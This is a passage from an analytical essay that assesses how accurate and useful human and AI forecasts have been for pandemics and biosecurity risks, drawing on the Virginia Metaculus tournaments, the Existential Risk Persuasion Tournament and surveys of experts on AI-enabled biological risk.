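The COVID-19 study that Cambeiro co-authored before the Omicron trial also found people and models about equally accurate. The published version, *Aggregating Human Judgment Probabilistic Predictions of Coronavirus Disease 2019 Transmission* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), compared people's predictions with those of a model ensemble, using six predictions each of weekly US cases and deaths. The average error for cases was 33.5% for people and 32.8% for the models. For deaths it was 7% and 10%. Six predictions are too few to show which is better, so the published paper's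 conclusion that the two had "similar accuracy" fits the results better than the summary's "often outperforming." Codi and colleagues also noted that people, unlike models, get tired and can answer only a limited number of questions.

The 2022 mpox outbreak was a harder test because there was less data. McAndrew and colleagues collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people on six questions between May and July. Individual forecasters generally underestimated the outbreak's eventual size, and the values they considered most likely were again tied to the latest count. The ensemble was more accurate than three simple statistical models when forecasting two to eight weeks ahead. One week ahead, it was less accurate than a random walk, which assumes that the number will stay about where it is.

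Beating these models is not much of an achievement, since McAndrew and colleagues chose them as baselines, not as serious attempts to predict mpox. They also suspect that some of the good scores were accidental. Several questions used a logarithmic scale, on which a forecast that looks reasonable can extend much higher than the person intended, and the wide range then happened to include the right answer. The ensemble also gave weight to impossible outcomes. A week before the deadline for the question on Canada, it gave a 10% chance that the total would be 38 cases or fewer, although the country had already reported 260.

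The crowd also forecast whether WHO would declare an international emergency, which it did on 23 July. The crowd put the probability at 39% both three weeks and two weeks before the declaration, and at 40% one week before. These forecasts gave officials no sign that a declaration was getting closer, although a 40% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happened.

Justin Crow, who coordinated forecasting at Virginia's health department and co-authored the Omicron preprint, still thought people had an advantage over models early in an outbreak. Crow (2022) pointed out in *Foresight & Public Health Preparedness* that models need data and take time to build, while a platform can post new questions quickly. The mpox questions were online within two weeks of the first reported case in London. Crow also wrote that models are poor at predicting peaks and troughs, but the Omicron trial showed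 that people have trouble with them too.

### What did Virginia do with the forecasts?

For Keep Virginia Safe, Metaculus suggested dozens of questions, and the department's officials ranked them, edited them and added their own. Staff then brought the forecasts to planning meetings and calls with local health departments, and at least once to the governor.

Metaculus's most specific example is about nurses. As the Omicron wave approached, the state knew how many hospital beds it had and university models projected how many it would need, but there was little information on staffing. Forecasts of travel nurses' pay helped fill that gap, and Metaculus reports that they contributed to "key decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility." It doesn't say what those decisions were, or what officials would have done without the forecasts.

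The Virginia Department of Health's *Modeling and Foresight during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) calls the forecasts "incredibly valuable" in times of high uncertainty, but lists only one key use for Metaculus. The department used the forecasts to anticipate how many virus samples the CDC would want for genetic sequencing in spring 2021, and later used the university's models instead. The clearest decision in the report is Virginia's pause on setting up field hospitals in April 2020, which saved a lot of money. Officials relied on models and outside advisers for that decision, a year before the partnership with Metaculus.

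Crow later thanked the forecasters in a message that a user called christian posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, writing that Virginia was "better able to navigate the Delta and Omicron waves" because of their work. But Metaculus conceded in its own report that "few were linked directly to policy decisions." This is more convincing than Crow's praise, because Metaculus had every reason to report a success. No decision is known to have come out differently because of the forecasts, though they quite possibly influenced some in ways that nobody recorded.

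Venkatramanan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the results demonstrate "the value of incorporating them into pandemic policymaking workflows." Three of the ten authors, including Cambeiro, worked for Metaculus and two for the health department, which also helped pay for the study. The accuracy figures are fairly safe from this conflict of interest because anyone can check the public data. The conclusion about policymaking is weaker because the study measured only how accurate the forecasts were, not what officials did with them. The authors do admit that writing good questions takes a lot of time and that they know little about when people update their forecasts or whether one person's answers are consistent with each other.

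Part of the difficulty was explaining the numbers. The department found that some people mistook model projections for firm predictions, while others saw the wide ranges and questioned whether the projections were useful. Some of its staff suspected the modelers of adjusting results to influence behavior. The modelers often didn't know exactly what decisions policymakers faced, and gave heavily qualified answers to people who "just need a number." Metaculus had similar trouble with the crowd forecasts. Staff turned forecasts of which month would have the most cases into a probability that the worst was over, but out-of-date predictions sometimes distorted the result.

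So even a department that has a probability may not know what to do with it. It would help if the department decided in advance what it would do at 30% that it wouldn't do at 10%, such as start hiring temporary nurses. IFP's advice to DARPA barely touches on this. The closest it comes is suggesting that program managers say which risks are allowable for a project.

Virginia began a second tournament in January 2023, meant to be more useful for operations and planning. The Virginia Department of Health's *Situation Update* (2023) for 15 September printed several of the forecasts, including an 8% chance that tropical weather would force an evacuation somewhere in the state that year. Two weeks later, according to Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023), state officials stopped consulting the forecasts, though the tournament continued until the following April. Metaculus gives no reason. The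 federal grant that paid for much of the department's modeling was due to end that July, so money may have mattered more than the quality of the forecasts.

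## Where do other advocates of forecasting agree and disagree with him?

Most people who promote forecasting would accept Cambeiro's method, since they too start from base rates, break rare events into steps and score their forecasts. But several doubt that a good record on short-term questions shows whom to believe about rare disasters, and they have different explanations for why officials so rarely act on forecasts.

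### Can short questions show whom to trust?

IFP advised DARPA to judge forecasters of distant, serious risks partly by their record on small questions. The proposal *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* similarly calls for tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while trying out ways to advance long-term debates. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, has also looked for a way to connect short-term accuracy with long-term debates. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) suggested combining scenarios, which are plausible stories about the future, with estimates of how likely each one is.

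Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who studied catastrophic risks, was more cautious. In *On Superforecasting with Robert de Neufville*, an April 2020 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, he said that superforecasters had proved their skill only up to about two years ahead. Forecasts involving small probabilities are also hard to judge. The night before the 2016 US election, he gave Hillary Clinton a 97% chance of winning. He had made more than 30 other forecasts at 97%, and all of them came true, so one failure is about what a well-calibrated person should expect. The Clinton forecast alone can't show whether he made a mistake or had bad luck.

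The platform he used also accepted only whole percentages, and he rounded anything below 0.5% to zero, so Scott Alexander's 0.35% estimate for a severe H5N1 pandemic would have become 0%.

For rare risks, de Neufville recommended breaking the forecast into steps, as Cambeiro later did for H5N1. De Neufville hoped to estimate some of the steps more accurately than the whole. That works if a step has its own history, such as how often a certain safety system fails. There was too little data on Cambeiro's eight steps for that.

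### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to compare superforecasters with experts on catastrophic risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Tetlock helps lead the institute. The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 experts in biological risk. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams and tried to persuade each other.

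The organizers kept the worst biological outcomes out of these discussions, in case somebody got dangerous ideas from them. Participants instead answered questions about those outcomes in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving written reasons. The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on the probability of a catastrophe from natural pathogens, with median estimates of 1% and 0.85%.

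The experts and superforecasters were much further apart on human extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that the experts gave a 1.01% chance that natural or engineered pathogens would cause extinction by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.012%, about 80 times less. However, only seven biological experts completed the second survey, and the organizers had recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk. Williams warns that the experts are unlikely to be representative of their field.

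None of these figures can be compared directly with Cambeiro's 19%, and someone could accept both his estimate and the superforecasters' 1%, because the questions differed. He asked about more than 20 million deaths, whereas 10% of humanity is about 800 million. His question covered ten years rather than the rest of the century, and it included laboratory leaks and engineered pathogens, which the 1% and 0.85% exclude.

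The tournament's main discussions used a lower threshold, more than 1% of humanity dead within five years, which is still about 80 million people. Cambeiro's base rate rests on two pandemics, the 1918 flu and COVID-19, and only the 1918 flu would meet this threshold. Most teams looked further back in history and settled on a yearly base rate of 0.3 to 0.35%, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Over ten years, that rate implies a chance of about 3%, compared with Cambeiro's starting figure of 16%. Most of the gap presumably comes from the different thresholds and historical periods.

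The teams' reasoning was much closer to Cambeiro's than their numbers were. They lowered their estimates because of vaccines, surveillance and better general health, and considered raising them because of travel and changes in land use, as Cambeiro did because of travel and contact with animals. For natural pathogens, most forecasters ended up below the historical rate, and so did Cambeiro. His final estimate of 19% falls to 9 or 10% without lab leaks and engineered pathogens, well below the 16% he started from.

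People disagree most about engineered pathogens, and readers can learn little from the tournament's headline figures. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about engineered pathogens overall, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and the use of bioweapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific ways a disaster could happen, or the experts may have had other dangers in mind. Breaking the forecast into a chain of steps, as Cambeiro does, would have shown which explanation was right.

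### What the short questions have shown so far

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. More importantly for IFP's advice, participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought the long-term disasters were. A government that listened only to the most accurate participants would therefore have heard much the same range of views about those disasters as one that listened to all of them.

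Short questions still have some use. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, so the questions separated careful forecasters from others, though they didn't help to choose among the careful ones. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Doing well on such questions is weak evidence that somebody understands rare upheavals.

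Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, had expected a muddled result. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he called it "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to settle who was right. He described a separate project in which 22 people argued about whether AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. They then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected the answer to the best question to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one point.

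The topic was AI, but the difficulty probably applies to engineered pathogens too, where people also disagree about how technology and governments will change over decades. To try to choose better questions, the institute's researchers worked from May 2022 to October 2023 on "conditional trees", a method of finding the earlier events that would be most informative about a distant one. IFP's advice would be stronger with a step like this, because a forecaster's score on questions that resolve soon may have nothing to do with the danger DARPA cares about.

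Karger also warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. People may be unable to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a 1% risk, in which case both estimates could be far too high. Differences in who chose to take part could instead have made the estimates too low, or their effects could have cancelled out. Some very worried experts may have been too busy to take part, while three superforecasters told him they saw too little risk to bother.

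He advised checking whether a decision depends on which group is right. Cambeiro's proposal to close mink farms is clearly worthwhile either way. A program costing tens of billions of dollars may not be, and in that case the government should admit that it doesn't know the risk well enough, instead of picking the forecaster it likes best.

### Why do officials rarely act on forecasts?

The forecasts may not be accurate enough to be worth the trouble. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin examined this in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), which the DARPA comment cites. Yagudin co-leads Samotsvety, the group Cambeiro belongs to, yet he and Leech became less confident in forecasters as they read the evidence.

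Leech and Yagudin traced the well-known claim that the best amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by 30% to an unpublished study. That study used a better method to combine the amateurs' forecasts than to combine the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. They concluded that top forecasters probably have a small advantage over experts and that combining several sources works best.

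They also described a project by the forecasting company Hypermind, which tracked how experts and experienced forecasters did on 217 infectious disease problems. The forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and people who were both did best. Cambeiro is both, so his success with COVID-19 is at least as good an argument for teaching epidemiologists to forecast as for hiring generalists.

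If the gain in accuracy is small, the reasoning behind a forecast matters more. Leech and Yagudin quote the superforecaster Michael Story as saying that Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, found a general explanation of what was going on more useful than forecasts during the pandemic. Karger similarly said that officials find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers on the internet and easier to rely on analysts who can explain what drives the outcome. De Neufville told the Future of Life Institute much the same thing in 2020.

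Cambeiro's articles do well by this standard because he lists every adjustment and step. Platforms often do worse. If a leaderboard counts all questions about equally, people climb it by spending a few minutes on each of many questions rather than days on an important one. Anyone who explains a good forecast also helps rivals copy it. Prizes for useful explanations can help. Karger's team paid them in the 2022 tournament, where forecasters voted on which teammates had helped most.

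*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, argues that the problem begins before anyone makes a forecast. Senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at, so precise answers to somebody else's questions are of little use to them. The adviser also describes how an official can send a briefing back as too technical, so that a percentage in it is removed before a minister sees it. In the adviser's view, a number is most useful when it reveals that two people in the same meeting have estimates 40 percentage points apart.

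The essay's argument calls for some caution because the adviser now runs the Swift Centre, which promotes applied forecasting, and complains in the essay about funders who prefer platforms to training officials. But Virginia's experience supports part of the argument. Officials there chose and edited the questions, and many of the forecasts were accurate, yet few led directly to a decision, so better questions and better accuracy are evidently not enough.

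For *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* (2026), Christen, Ombajo and colleagues surveyed 143 people from 46 countries, most of whom had taken part in discussions of COVID-19 policy, and interviewed 13. The interviews suggested that people believed a forecast because they trusted those who made it and because it fit local conditions, not only because of its statistical quality.

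The interviewees gave clearer examples of forecasts affecting decisions than Virginia has. An official in Iceland said a university team's projections helped justify rapidly expanding intensive care. In Malawi, forecasts guided where treatment centers were located, and in Madagascar, daily forecasts guided where ambulances went. But the interviewees were recalling events from several years earlier. Christen and colleagues also recruited largely through professional networks, so their sample probably has too many people who like forecasts. The survey covers epidemic forecasts in general, and much of its evidence concerns models rather than crowds of forecasters.

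Cambeiro tends to lead with a probability, which the survey suggests may work less well in poorer countries. In rich countries, 72% of respondents valued an explicit statement of uncertainty, compared with 23% in the poorest countries, where only 19 respondents worked. In low- and lower-middle-income countries together, 47% reported that colleagues didn't understand how the models worked, compared with 3% in rich countries. Cambeiro wanted more testing for H5N1 in Asia and Africa, and a 4% estimate may be the wrong way to make that case to some governments there.

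The figure communicated most often was the projected effect of an intervention, which 65% of respondents mentioned. Cambeiro's H5N1 article has no such projection. Williams regrets that the 2022 tournament also lacked them, and suggests asking for the risk under different policies.

### AI as a biological risk

In July 2023, the Institute for Progress (IFP) advised the White House science office on a national AI strategy. *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (IFP, 2023) has no byline, but IFP lists it under Cambeiro's name. It argues that AI could detect outbreaks sooner, improve disease models and help human forecasters predict new biological risks. AI could also help people with little expertise cause harm and help skilled groups design more dangerous pathogens.

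IFP recommended testing language models for dangerous biological abilities before their release, supported screening orders for synthetic DNA, and suggested controlling access to the riskiest biological design tools. But it gave no probabilities for the dangers these measures address, which is surprising in a document connected with someone who had argued that governments need at least rough numbers.

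Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 top forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

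Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model from OpenAI had done so by April 2025. Based on their own answers, the experts should have estimated the risk to be five times as high as they did.

The experts also thought that safeguards would help a great deal. In one scenario, in which AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies made their models harder to misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. IFP's recommendations needed estimates like these, which show how much difference experts expect a policy to make.

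### Why did forecasters underestimate AI?

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had already greatly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. The worst miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely.

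The Forecasting Research Institute found, however, that superforecasters overestimated progress on hydrogen from renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both hydrogen and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

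Forecasters have continued to misjudge AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but, like Benjamin Todd himself, still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

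A few forecasters made the opposite mistake and overestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked a detailed scenario they had helped write and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the speed it predicted. They later raised this figure to about 75%. The superforecasters' underestimates are therefore not a good reason to believe whoever predicts the fastest change.

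For Cambeiro's approach, the misses are a warning about relying on base rates when something is growing quickly. The Virginia forecasters made a similar error with Omicron by staying too close to the latest case count. A pandemic estimate that depends on AI can therefore go out of date within months. In March 2023, Cambeiro added 4 percentage points to his ten-year forecast for easier engineering of pathogens. The forecast would have been more useful if he had also said how far the figure should rise if AI passed a particular test, because readers could then have updated it themselves.

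But the misses don't show that 19% was too low. People were wrong about how soon AI would gain certain abilities, and nobody yet knows whether they were also wrong about how often those abilities lead to an epidemic. The 1.5% is also a guess, from a group that had just misjudged AI, and it concerns 100,000 deaths, a threshold 200 times lower than Cambeiro's. The misses are weak evidence about forecasts of natural outbreaks, where AI plays a smaller part. None of these studies reports a separate score for Cambeiro.

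### AI systems as forecasters

AI has meanwhile become much better at forecasting than IFP's 2023 comment anticipated. A year ago, de Neufville thought that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cites a July announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasting systems, but the rankings are public.

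AI superforecasters are usually ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In November, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Hiring a team of human superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

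This removes one practical objection to IFP's plan for DARPA. Human forecasters can answer only so many questions, but an agency could now ask an AI system about hundreds of early steps toward misuse and update the answers every day. A health department could do the same at the start of an outbreak. Officials would still have to know what to ask and what to do with the answers, and in Virginia both were harder than finding forecasters.

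Matching people on traditional questions also doesn't show that AI can judge a 1% risk, because proving that takes as many years of outcomes for an AI system as for a person. Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the open problems. These are hard to score whether a person or an AI makes them, because if the government funds a vaccine program, nobody sees what would have happened without it.
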